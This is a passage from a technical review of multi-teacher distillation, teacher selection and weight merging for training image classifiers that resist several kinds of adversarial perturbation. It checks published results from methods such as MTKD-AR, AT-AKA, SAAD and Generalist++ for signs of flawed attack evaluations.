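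Using four teachers instead of one makes a much larger difference. Taken at face value, the results mean that a student trained with uniform averaging gains the strengths of all four teachers and loses 2 points of clean accuracy. That would be remarkable, because adversarial training on several attacks usually compromises between them. But Ullah and colleagues do not compare the student with a single network trained directly on all four attacks, with AVG or MAX, so it is unclear whether the teachers are needed. They also do not report union accuracy.

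Training the student on clean images takes little computation, but it requires four adversarially trained teachers. The method saves computation only if the same teachers are used to train several students.

### Reasons to doubt the attacks

On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the standard 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. In 2024, its best CIFAR-10 networks scored about 72% at 8/255. For a closer comparison, *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (2023) gives 54.23% for a ResNet-18 trained with AdaAD, which attacks the student during distillation.

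MTKD-AR's student is a small network that never trained on attacked images, yet it scored 82.76% under PGD at three times the radius. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, but accuracy under the two usually differs by only several points.

The scale of the inputs might account for part of this. Many programs standardise each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. On that scale, a budget of 0.1 would correspond to about 6/255. Ullah and colleagues do not state which scale they used. Even at 6/255, it would be extraordinary for accuracy to drop by only 1.2 points from clean to attacked images.

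The result is also hard to reconcile with Goldblum and colleagues' clean-image experiments. MTKD-AR gives the soft labels a weight of 0.3, but Goldblum and colleagues' student had already fallen to 2.73% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.5. Their networks, temperature and teachers were different, so their experiments don't refute the result, but MTKD-AR would have to avoid a collapse that they found with a similar loss.

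The results for students with a single teacher give a more direct reason for caution. The PGD teacher's student scored 80.78% under PGD but 37.06% under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack at the same budget. FGSM fooled the student on about 63% of the images and PGD on about 19%, so PGD missed an effective perturbation for at least about 44% of them. The student's true accuracy within that budget is therefore no higher than about 37%. Likewise, the other three students scored 80% to 82% under their own teacher's attack and 37% to 47% under the others.

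If PGD failed this badly on one student, its result on the four-teacher student needs independent confirmation. Several of the standard signs of a failed attack appear in the two papers:

- **A one-step attack does more harm than a many-step attack in the same ball.** This is the case just described.
- **Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images.** An attacker can always leave an image alone, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The four-teacher student scored 84.47% under FFGSM and 83.91% on clean images. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained on FGSM scored 97.34% under FGSM and 92.09% on clean images.
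- **Accuracy rises as the budget grows.** A larger ball contains every change in a smaller one. On MNIST, the student of the FGSM teacher scored 44.82% under RFGSM at a budget of 0.2 and 50.74% at 0.3.

The cause is not clear from these signs. One possibility is masked gradients, to which Goldblum and colleagues attribute the apparent success of defensive distillation. If training at a high temperature makes the top logit exceed the others by more than about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds every other class's probability to exactly zero. The gradient is then also zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But MTKD-AR's temperature is only 5, and its teachers train at a normal temperature, so there is no particular reason to expect such extreme logits. This kind of masking would also stop both FGSM and PGD, whereas here FGSM often succeeded where PGD failed.

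Another possibility is that the attacks targeted a different network from the one under test. Both papers describe the attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker can read the network's weights and gradients. But Ullah and colleagues also write in the preprint that, after attacking a model, they tested the attack on a clone with the same architecture. Perturbations made for one network are often less effective against another. If the scores came from transferred perturbations, they would be weak evidence of the student's robustness to an attacker with full access to it.

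A third possibility is that a network trained on single-step attacks learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation, which could explain the Fashion-MNIST score. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label.

The reported figures also contain some unlikely coincidences. On MNIST, the FFGSM, RFGSM and PGD teachers scored 91.32%, 93.29% and 90.94% under their own attacks. Their three students, trained separately, have exactly the same three scores. In the preprint, the clean scores of the undefended network and the four-teacher student are swapped between two tables. In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the row for the "single best teacher" repeats all five scores of the FGSM teacher's student. Copying errors could explain all of these coincidences, but the coincidences make it harder to know which network each figure describes.

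Ullah and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check the reported robustness. They would need to craft every attack against the final student, include one that doesn't use gradients, and count an image as correct only if the student classifies it correctly under every attack within the perturbation budget. Another useful test is to raise that budget to 0.5 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. An attacker could then turn any image into the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed about 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten balanced classes.

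### AT-AKA: teachers that label different attacked images

AT-AKA (adversarial training via adaptive knowledge amalgamation), a 2024 method, gives each teacher a differently attacked copy of the image during distillation, and the student learns from a combination of their outputs. In MTKD-AR, by contrast, all the teachers label the same clean image.

The copies come from Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a procedure that moves several points at once. In its general form, with L for the loss, n for the number of copies and η for the step size, it updates copy i as follows:

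xᵢ ← xᵢ + (η/n) · Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) · ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

The function k is close to 1 when two copies are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. The first term in the brackets moves the copies towards higher loss, as PGD does. The second pushes them apart, so they should end up as different attacks instead of versions of the same one. *Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization for Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had already used SVGD to find varied attacks on a teacher, then trained a student to match the teacher on them.

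How far the copies spread depends on the width σ in the function k = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²). AT-AKA sets σ to 0.001. If distance is Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the push between two copies practically disappears once they are 0.01 apart. Two random perturbations in the l∞ ball of radius 8/255 are about 1.4 apart. So unless the copies start nearly identical, they would move independently, much like separate attacks from different starting points.

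Either way, the copies all lie in one l∞ ball. AT-AKA's teachers face different attacks, but they do not specialise in different perturbation types.

### Four rules for combining teachers

Let Lᵢ be the cross-entropy loss of teacher i on its own attacked copy. AT-AKA's developers tried four ways of combining the teachers:

- The **hardest** rule uses only the logits of the teacher with the highest loss.
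- The **linear** rule averages the logits with weights λᵢ = Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ.
- The **softmax** rule averages the logits with weights λᵢ = exp(βLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βLⱼ), where β is a setting that they fixed at 1.
- The **Pareto** rule averages the teachers' probabilities, with whatever weights bring the average closest to the student's current prediction.

The softmax rule ranges from plain averaging to putting all the weight on the hardest teacher, depending on β. At β = 0, every exponential equals 1, so each of n teachers gets a weight of 1/n. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(βL_max), where L_max is the highest loss, turns the hardest teacher's term into 1 and every other term into exp(−β(L_max − Lᵢ)). As β grows, these other terms shrink towards zero unless Lᵢ = L_max, so the weight moves to the hardest teacher, or is split equally if several are tied.

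For teachers with losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, the weights are:

| Rule | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1.0 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0 (plain averaging) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Linear | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| Softmax, β = 3 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Hardest | 0% | 0% | 100% |

AT-AKA's developers say the softmax rule puts more weight on high losses than the linear rule does. That is true in this example, but it depends on the size of the losses, because the linear weights depend on the ratios between losses and the softmax weights depend on the differences. If all three losses were ten times smaller, the linear weights would stay the same, while the softmax weights at β = 1 would be 31%, 33% and 36%.

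These rules resemble the choice between AVG and MAX, but AT-AKA's hardest rule is based on the teachers' losses, whereas MAX and MAT-MAX choose the attack with the highest loss on the network being trained. The student may already be robust to the attack with the highest teacher loss, and may fail on an attack that all the teachers handle well.

The hardest rule also selects the teacher whose label is least accurate. A loss of 2.0 means the teacher gives the correct class a probability of only 14%, so its top choice may well be wrong. MTKD-AR is designed to do the opposite and give the most weight to reliable teachers. The hardest rule may still be useful, because an uncertain label can make the student less overconfident on difficult images, and the loss in AT-AKA also includes the true label. But when a teacher is confidently wrong, the hardest and softmax rules pass on more of its error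 than plain averaging would.

The Pareto rule is meant to settle conflicts between teachers by moving the student closer to all of them at once where possible. Its target is the weighted average of the teachers' predictions that is closest to the student's own prediction. Suppose there are two classes, and three teachers give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the student gives 0.2, the closest average is 0.3, so the third teacher gets all the weight. If the student gives 0.5, some weighted average also equals 0.5, so the target matches the student's prediction and distillation has no effect on that image. Any change would bring the student closer to one teacher and further from another.

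With ten classes and three teachers, an exact match will be rare, but the rule still chooses the target that requires the least change from the student. It therefore shares a weakness with MTKD-AR's cosine weights, because a student that makes a mistake will learn mostly from the teachers that agree with it.

### What the AT-AKA experiments found

AT-AKA's developers tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three teachers, all wide ResNets. The softmax rule gave the highest robust accuracy in most cases. Its scores at an l∞ radius of 8/255 were:

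| Dataset | Student | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 65.88% | 64.20% | 54.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 66.44% | 64.34% | 54.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 40.81% | 38.10% | 31.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 40.01% | 38.91% | 30.94% |

These scores are far more plausible than MTKD-AR's, and the attacks rank in the expected order, although the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is large. The developers tuned α, the weight on the teachers' output, for each experiment and reported the best result, which could inflate the scores somewhat.

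They also ran two ablations on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student. In one, they replaced the SVGD copies with PGD attacks from different starting points. In the other, they applied the four rules to an ensemble version of RSLAD, an earlier method that uses a robust teacher's soft labels in every term of the loss.

| Rule | AT-AKA with PGD copies: PGD test | AT-AKA with PGD copies: AutoAttack | RSLAD: PGD test | RSLAD: AutoAttack |
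|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 54.44% | 48.28% | 57.34% | 52.17% |
| Linear | 55.71% | 50.02% | 57.57% | 52.62% |
| Softmax | 57.02% | 50.51% | 57.62% | 52.27% |
| Pareto | 60.18% | 50.04% | 57.19% | 52.17% |

With PGD copies, following only the hardest teacher did worst, scoring 2.2 points below the softmax rule under AutoAttack. The other three rules were within half a point of each other, as were all four rules in RSLAD. These appear to be single runs, so the results support spreading the weight over several teachers but do not show which way of spreading it is best. The AT-AKA rows omit plain averaging, the β = 0 case.

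The source of the attacked copies mattered more than the rule. With the softmax rule, using SVGD copies raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.51% to 54.80%. This gain is hard to explain if the kernel width σ is 0.001, because SVGD should then behave much like separate attacks. The reported σ may refer to a different scale, or the gain may come from another difference between the procedures, such as the size or direction of the steps.

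AT-AKA's advantage is also smaller under AutoAttack. With the softmax rule, it beat RSLAD by 6.6 points under PGD but by only 2.5 under AutoAttack, so more than half of the apparent gain came from attacks that PGD failed to find. The problem is clearer for the Pareto rule with PGD copies. It scored 60.18% under PGD, which was the highest score in the ablation and above its own 58.43% under one-step FGSM, but only 50.04% under AutoAttack.

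AutoAttack accuracy rose with the number of teachers, from 42.02% with one to 50.49% with two and 54.80% with three. But the number of attacked copies always equals the number of teachers, so the gain could come from the added teachers, the added attacks or both. Giving three attacked copies to a single teacher would help separate the two effects.

The final score is also only 0.6 points above the 54.23% that *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* reports for a ResNet-18 with one teacher. The two methods used different training settings, so the gap is weak evidence about which is better, but using three teachers did not produce an obvious improvement.

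Every test of AT-AKA used attacks within the l∞ ball. The only tests outside it used a variant called CAT-AKA, in which three equal networks teach each other. On CIFAR-10, the best of the three ResNet-18s scored 46.79% against an attack that adds artificial fog, the highest score in that comparison. There are no published results for AT-AKA or MTKD-AR against l2 or l1 attacks, where the conflict between perturbation types would appear.

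## Which teachers pass on robustness and which preserve clean accuracy

MTKD-AR and AT-AKA weight their teachers by similarity or loss, which assumes that every teacher is worth learning from. A teacher's robust accuracy is a poor predictor of whether it is. Some of the most robust networks produce weak students, and a teacher with no robustness can still help a student classify clean images. This evidence comes from four studies that all train on l∞ perturbations with a radius of 8/255, and none of them uses teachers trained on different norms.

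### A separate teacher for clean images

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and a student that copies a robust teacher tends to inherit the drop. *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with MTARD, a method that uses one teacher trained only on clean images and one adversarially trained teacher. On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher scored 93.18% on clean images and 0% under PGD, while the robust teacher scored 84.91% and 55.30%. The clean teacher's lack of robustness does no direct harm because it labels only clean images.

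If x is a clean image and x′ is the same image after an attack on the student, the loss is

L = (1 − w) · KL(student and clean teacher on x) + w · KL(student and robust teacher on x′)

True labels appear only in the attack. Unlike the specialists in MAT, the robust teacher labels the attacked image itself.

A fixed w might let one teacher dominate, so MTARD adjusts it at every update. It divides each of the two KL losses by its value at the start of training, then moves w slightly towards the robust loss's share of the total. Suppose the robust loss has fallen from 2.0 to 1.5 and the clean loss from 1.0 to 0.3. The relative losses are 0.75 and 0.30, so the robust loss's share is 0.75/1.05, or 71%. With the update rate of 0.025 that Zhao and colleagues used, a w of 0.500 rises to 0.505. The teacher that the student is learning from more slowly therefore gains weight. One drawback is that a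 loss may fall slowly because its task is harder, and the weighting will then keep shifting towards that task however well the student is doing.

Zhao and colleagues report their largest gains under Square Attack, which searches for harmful changes by querying the network instead of using gradients. For MobileNetV2 students, a score combining clean and robust accuracy was 6.87 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 5.12 points higher on CIFAR-100 than with earlier adversarial training and distillation methods. A combined score can rise because of clean accuracy alone, so these gains are not evidence that the second teacher made the students more robust.

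A more recent comparison, *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026), reports clean and robust accuracy separately. It starts from a method with one robust teacher. An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps what helps to predict the label and discards as much else as possible. The original method approximates this by having the student match both the teacher's soft labels and its internal features, which are the numbers its intermediate layers compute.

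Takahashi and colleagues added a clean teacher in two ways. In double distillation, it supplies only soft labels for clean images, while in joint distillation it also supplies internal features. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 variant. The harmonic mean combines clean and AutoAttack accuracy and is low if either is low.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Harmonic mean |
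|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher only | 83.25% | 54.53% | 51.81% | 63.87% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 54.71% | 51.69% | 64.02% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 54.77% | 51.89% | 64.16% |

The clean teacher added about 0.8 points of clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. In a second setup, with different regularization and a longer training attack, joint distillation gained 0.8 points on clean images but lost 0.4 under AutoAttack. The original method did best with the smallest students, possibly because they lack the capacity to learn from two very different teachers. Takahashi and colleagues describe their methods as competitive with B-MTARD, the successor to MTARD, particularly on the harmonic mean.

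These gains are modest. The MAT generalists, which had no clean teacher, also had higher clean accuracy than their baselines, though their training differed in other ways.

### Fifteen robust teachers and one student

Lee and Chung (2025) tested whether more robust teachers produce more robust students in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. They distilled each of 15 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench into a ResNet-18 with six different methods, attacking the student during training. RobustBench names each network after the first author and year of its paper. The student scores below are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over the six methods, and the last column is explained in the next part.

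| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher, AutoAttack | Students, AutoAttack | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson2024 | WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 43.2% | 20% |
| Wang2023 | WRN-70-16 | 70.7% | 46.4% | 37% |
| Cui2023 | WRN-28-10 | 67.7% | 48.1% | 54% |
| Rebuffi2021 | WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.2% | 68% |
| Gowal2021 | WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 42.1% | 15% |
| Dai2021 | WRN-28-10 | 61.6% | 41.8% | 22% |
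| Carmon2019 | WRN-28-10 | 59.5% | 48.5% | 65% |
| Chen2021 | WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| Sehwag2021 | ResNet-18 | 55.5% | 45.4% | 37% |

The most robust teacher, Bartoldson2024, was 16.8 points more robust than Chen2021, but its students were 8.7 points less robust than Chen2021's. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between teacher and student robustness is about −0.3, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few teachers.

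A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%. Lee and Chung call a teacher effective if its students averaged more than 3 points above this, and ineffective if they averaged more than 3 points below. Three teachers were effective (Rebuffi2021 and two versions of Chen2021), three were ineffective (Bartoldson2024, Gowal2021 and Dai2021), and the other nine fell in between.

The results do not fit well with the usual explanation for such failures, a capacity gap in which the teacher is too large for the student to imitate. Four of the teachers share the WRN-28-10 architecture, yet their students range from 41.8% to 48.5%. Sehwag2021 has the same architecture as its students, which still fell short of the TRADES baseline. How a teacher was trained seems to matter at least as much as its architecture.

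Lee and Chung's results are relevant to methods that mix different kinds of teacher, such as DARHT, which Deng and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*. But each student in Lee and Chung's work had only one teacher, so the results do not show whether a varied group of teachers works better than a uniform one.

### Attacks that transfer from student to teacher

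Good teachers differed from bad ones in how they responded to attacks on the student. Lee and Chung compare the teacher's predictions on three versions of an image: clean, altered to attack the student, and altered to attack the teacher. They call the image transferable if the teacher's prediction on the version that attacks the student is at least as close, by KL divergence, to its prediction on the version that attacks the teacher as to its prediction on the clean version.

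Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 on a clean photograph and 0.60 under an attack designed for the teacher, with "dog" taking the rest. If an attack designed for the student lowers the teacher's probability for "cat" to 0.70, the divergence is 0.15 from the clean prediction and 0.02 from the attacked one, so the image is transferable. If it lowers the probability only to 0.85, the divergences are 0.01 and 0.15, and the image is not transferable. The teacher still answers "cat" in both cases, because an attack can transfer in this sense by lowering the teacher's confidence without changing its answer.

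Across the 15 teachers, the correlation between the share of transferable images and student robustness is about 0.94. This correlation is not decisive, because Lee and Chung measured the share using students trained by the same teachers. Attacks generated with a good student may transfer better because the student has learned to resemble its teacher.

The proposed explanation is overconfidence. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how uncertain a prediction is. For ten classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. Ineffective teachers had low entropy on the student's attacked images, so their soft labels were close to the true labels and carried little extra information. Students trained by these teachers overfitted. With Gowal2021 as the teacher, PGD accuracy on test images fell by 7.0 points between the best epoch and the last, compared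 with 0.15 points for Chen2021.

Lee and Chung changed the teacher's confidence directly by mixing increasing amounts of the true label into Rebuffi2021's soft labels. They then trained students on different halves of the data and compared their predictions on attacked test images. The more true label they added, the more the students disagreed, and students that disagreed more also tended to overfit more. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the teacher stayed the same. The result also fits Goldblum and colleagues' earlier finding that a small weight on true labels sharply reduced the robustness students could inherit from clean images.

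### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Lee and Chung's own method, SAAD, weights images rather than teachers. It multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's attacked image. In a two-class problem, a prediction of 0.70 and 0.30 has an entropy of 0.61, and one of 0.99 and 0.01 has 0.06, so the first image's loss would get about 11 times the weight.

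For the two teachers that Lee and Chung checked, this favours few images on which the teacher is wrong. Even among the fifth of attacked training images with the highest entropy, both teachers were right on more than 94%. Correcting the remaining mistakes made almost no difference to the student.

With Gowal2021 as the teacher, SAAD reached 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.69% on clean images. The best earlier method, IGDM, reached 44.76% and 85.67%. Part of the difference comes from weight averaging, which SAAD uses and ordinary IGDM does not. When Lee and Chung added weight averaging to IGDM, the robustness gap shrank from 5.6 points to 2.2.

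A variant called SAAD-C recovers clean accuracy without a second teacher. The robust teacher's labels for clean images are still useful even when it is overconfident on the attacked versions, so SAAD-C adds a distillation loss on clean images that emphasizes these cases. Clean accuracy rose to 86.39%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell only to 49.72%. The results are sensitive to the weight of this loss, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased clean accuracy to 88.13% but cut AutoAttack accuracy to 42.65%.

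Choosing a better teacher helped more than reweighting the images. With the larger version of Chen2021 as the teacher, plain IGDM reached 52.55% and SAAD reached 52.69%. Both results were higher than SAAD's with the more robust Gowal2021.

### Training images the student cannot learn

Low entropy predicts a bad teacher but doesn't explain why a teacher's confidence would harm the student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the harm to a particular set of training images.

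Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and tested each network at its most robust epoch on attacked training images. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 images, which Lee and Chung call robustly unlearnable. Which images qualify depends on the network and the attack. The same procedure found 8,979 such images for the smaller MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a WRN-34-10. For ResNet-18, the number fell to 642 at an attack radius of 4/255 and 38 at 2/255.

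A large teacher may recognize some of these images from features the student cannot use. If the teacher labels them confidently, the student can match the labels only by memorizing accidental details of each image.

Lee and Chung prove that this can happen in a simplified two-class model. Each input has several patches, one carrying a signal that reveals the label and the others containing random noise. The signal is a feature u in learnable inputs and a different feature v in unlearnable inputs. The student is a two-layer network whose weights cannot respond to v. Both teachers recognise u, but only the "bad" teacher recognises v. The "good" teacher gives the two classes equal probability on unlearnable inputs.

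The gradient for the correct class's logit is again the student's probability minus the teacher's. On an unlearnable input, the student's probability starts near 0.5. The good teacher's probability is also 0.5, so the gradient is close to zero and the student has almost nothing to fit. The bad teacher's is close to 1, so the gradient is about −0.5. Training keeps pushing the logit up, and since the student cannot detect v, it can raise the logit only by responding to the noise. Ordinary adversarial training has the same effect, because a true label gives the correct class a probability of 1.

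The student learns u from either teacher, but with the bad teacher it also memorizes the noise of at least one unlearnable input. An attacker can then add a little of that noise to a new input to override the signal from u. The theorem gives a robust error of nearly one half or more on new learnable inputs, which is no better than guessing. With the good teacher, the error approaches zero, even when training runs long enough for the bad teacher's student to start memorizing.

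The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The student cannot detect v at all, whereas a real network might learn a difficult feature partially. The number of unlearnable inputs can grow only logarithmically with the input dimension, but on CIFAR-10 they make up a tenth of the training set. During training the attacker can change only the signal patch, but at test time it can also use the noise directions. Lee and Chung present this restriction as an idealization that makes the failure more striking. It could also make memorization easier, since real adversarial training would penalize some of the student's reliance on noise.

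### Testing the explanation on CIFAR-10

Lee and Chung therefore tested the mechanism on photographs. They started with a training set of learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, ResNet-18 networks became less robust under ordinary adversarial training and with Gowal2021 as the teacher. Robust test accuracy stayed stable with Chen2021 as the teacher, even at 20%. The student trained with Chen2021 never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, which suggests that it did not fit some of the unlearnable images.

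In another test, they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained without a teacher. The network fitted these labels almost perfectly, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct ones. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe damage. So a ResNet-18 seems to gain little from the correct labels of unlearnable images, which is the theory's central premise.

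The theory gives a less complete explanation of why some teachers are overconfident. In the model, the bad teacher has learned a real feature that the student lacks. But Lee and Chung also trained students with earlier versions of the same ResNet-18 as teachers. A version saved at its most robust epoch reduced overfitting, and one saved at the end of training made it worse. Both teachers had the same capacity as the student, and the later one had presumably become confident by memorizing. Memorization might also explain why Sehwag2021, which is no larger than its students, was a poor teacher for them.

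### Choosing a teacher by entropy

The practical result is a way to rank teachers before distillation:

1. Train one network with ordinary adversarial training and keep the version from its most robust epoch.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack, as an inexpensive substitute for the set found with 60 networks.
3. Run each candidate teacher on attacked versions of these images and average the entropy of its predictions.
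4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

For 19 RobustBench teachers, the correlation between this average and student robustness was above 0.9. The teachers' clean and robust accuracies had little predictive value. Lee and Chung also compared two teachers using five distillation methods:

| Teacher | Teacher's entropy | Teacher, AutoAttack | Students, clean | Students, PGD | Students, AutoAttack | Fall from best epoch |
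|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal2021, WRN-70-16 | 0.059 | 66.10% | 84.33% | 42.46% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| Chen2021, WRN-34-20 | 1.882 | 57.71% | 85.10% | 54.97% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The more uncertain teacher produced students that were 9.9 points more robust under AutoAttack and slightly more accurate on clean images. Early stopping would remove part of the robustness advantage. Adding back the PGD accuracy lost after the best epoch gives about 49.7% and 55.5%, which reduces the gap from 12.5 points to 5.8.

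High entropy is useful only in a teacher that is already robust. A network that gave every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy, but a student could learn nothing useful from it. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become by ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, so the entropy test supplements a check on robustness.

### What this could mean for norm-specific teachers

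The problem may well be worse with l∞, l2 and l1 specialists, though this is an inference from these findings. Since union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any single attack, a generalist will probably have more unlearnable images than a specialist of the same size. An l1 specialist could be rightly confident about images on which the generalist cannot be robust to all three attacks, and training on its labels would then encourage memorization.

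The choice of teacher may also matter more for some perturbation types than for others. When Lee and Chung reduced the l∞ radius from 8/255 to 2/255, the gap between the best and worst students of four teachers shrank from 13.6 points to 2.0. A teacher specialized in a perturbation type that leaves few images unlearnable might do little harm even if overconfident.

MAT's mix of soft and true labels may be a weakness, since adding true labels made Rebuffi2021's students less stable. But Liu and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell when true labels had too little weight. Correction from true labels may have mattered more for their peer networks, which were still training, than it would for a fully trained teacher.

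The entropy test could be run separately for each perturbation type. For l1, for example, different l1 specialists would be compared on the images that a generalist trained without teachers misclassifies under l1 attack. If the l∞ results carry over, the best teacher would be a specialist that is robust to l1 attacks but uncertain about those images, even if another specialist has a higher l1 score.

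## Combining specialists by merging weights or routing inputs

In distillation, the student learns from its teachers' predictions without using their weights. Merging instead averages the weights of several specialists into one network. Routing keeps the specialists, or parts of them, and adds a gate that sets how much each one contributes for each image. Neither method has to pass on robustness through soft labels, but merging works only with closely related networks, and an attacker can manipulate the gate used in routing.

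### Why unrelated networks cannot be averaged

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two hidden units, each of which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In network A, the first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, which always gives x. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also returns x. Averaging the two sets of weights gives each hidden unit an input of (x − x)/2 = 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input. Averaging the two networks' predictions would still give x.

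Networks trained from different random starts have thousands of units in different orders, so averaging their weights can combine unrelated units. Distillation avoids this problem because the student compares its probabilities for named classes with the teacher's, and "cat" is the same output in every network. The teacher can even have a different architecture. Goldblum and colleagues used a wide ResNet to teach a MobileNetV2, although the two networks can't be averaged because their weights don't line up.

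The usual remedy is to give the specialists a common ancestor. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), Croce and others trained one robust network and briefly fine-tuned copies of it, each against a different threat. The copies stay similar enough to combine into what the field calls a model soup:

θ = w∞ · θ∞ + w₂ · θ₂ + w₁ · θ₁

where θ∞, θ₂ and θ₁ are the weights of the three specialists and the mixing shares w add up to 1. A soup can also include a network trained for clean accuracy.

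A soup is easy to adjust after training. Someone who needs more l1 robustness can raise w₁, recompute the weights and test the result, whereas a distilled student would need more training. Croce and others adapted soups to new kinds of image change using only a few examples. But averaging doesn't optimize anything, so only testing can show whether a mixture resists all the attacks at once.

### Generalist++: averaging during training

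Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, merge specialists repeatedly while they train. Each specialist, which they call a base learner, has its own task, and all of them have the same architecture. The merged network is the global learner. With one learner for l∞ and one for l2, training goes as follows:

1. Attack the l∞ learner with l∞ perturbations and the l2 learner with l2 perturbations, and update each on its own attacked images.
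2. Move the global learner slightly towards a mixture of the two: θg ← 0.999 · θg + 0.001 · (γ · θ∞ + (1 − γ) · θ₂).
3. Repeat for every minibatch. From epoch 75 of 120 onwards, replace both learners' weights with θg every five epochs.

Each update changes θg very little, but the changes add up. With minibatches of 128 images, five epochs of CIFAR-10 contain 1,955 updates, and 0.999 to the power of 1,955 is about 0.14. So by the next redistribution, only about 14% of the global learner comes from the weights last copied to the learners, and the rest comes from the learners' weights since then.

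Redistributing the shared weights too often or too rarely gives worse results. Wang, Mo and colleagues tried intervals from one to seven epochs in a version with a third learner for clean images. Redistributing every epoch left the learners too little time to specialize, which lowered clean and l2 accuracy, and an interval of seven was slightly worse than five. They also derived a bound on how sensitive the global learner is to a change in one training image. One term in the bound is proportional to the squared distance between each learner's weights and the last shared weights. The bound assumes that the network's output curves only gently as its weights change, which is plausible near the shared weights but not far from them.

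The best schedule for the mixing share γ held the l∞ learner's share at 1 through three of its four breakpoints and then lowered it to 0. If the breakpoints are evenly spaced, the share stays at 1 until epoch 80, and the first redistribution, at epoch 75, would copy an average of the l∞ learner alone into both learners. If so, Generalist++ is close to a model soup, because it trains one robust network before specializing copies of it and averaging them. Lowering the share earlier gave worse results. Wang, Mo and colleagues say the learners had not yet specialized enough, but the learners' weights may also have been incompatible.

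Training never attacks the global learner. With ten steps per attack, training on two norms takes 20 attack steps per image, the same as AVG and half as many as MAT-AVG. Each learner can also have its own optimizer. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, helped the clean learner but made the l∞ and l2 learners less robust.

### What Generalist++ achieved across norms

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with radii of 8/255 for l∞ and 128/255 (about 0.5) for l2. The RAMP method keeps a single network's logits close together under different attacks.

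| Network | Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | Mean of l∞ and l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AVG | 85.61% | 39.48% | 61.34% | 50.41% |
| ResNet-18 | MSD | 82.91% | 46.08% | 58.97% | 52.53% |
| ResNet-18 | RAMP | 82.00% | 48.32% | 55.57% | 51.95% |
| ResNet-18 | Generalist++, l∞ and l2 | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% | 55.67% |
| ResNet-18 | Generalist++, l∞, l2 and clean | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% | 53.32% |
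| Wide ResNet | MSD | 86.27% | 46.65% | 67.12% | 56.89% |
| Wide ResNet | RAMP | 80.18% | 50.00% | 58.92% | 54.46% |
| Wide ResNet | Generalist++, l∞ and l2 | 88.10% | 53.29% | 68.07% | 60.68% |

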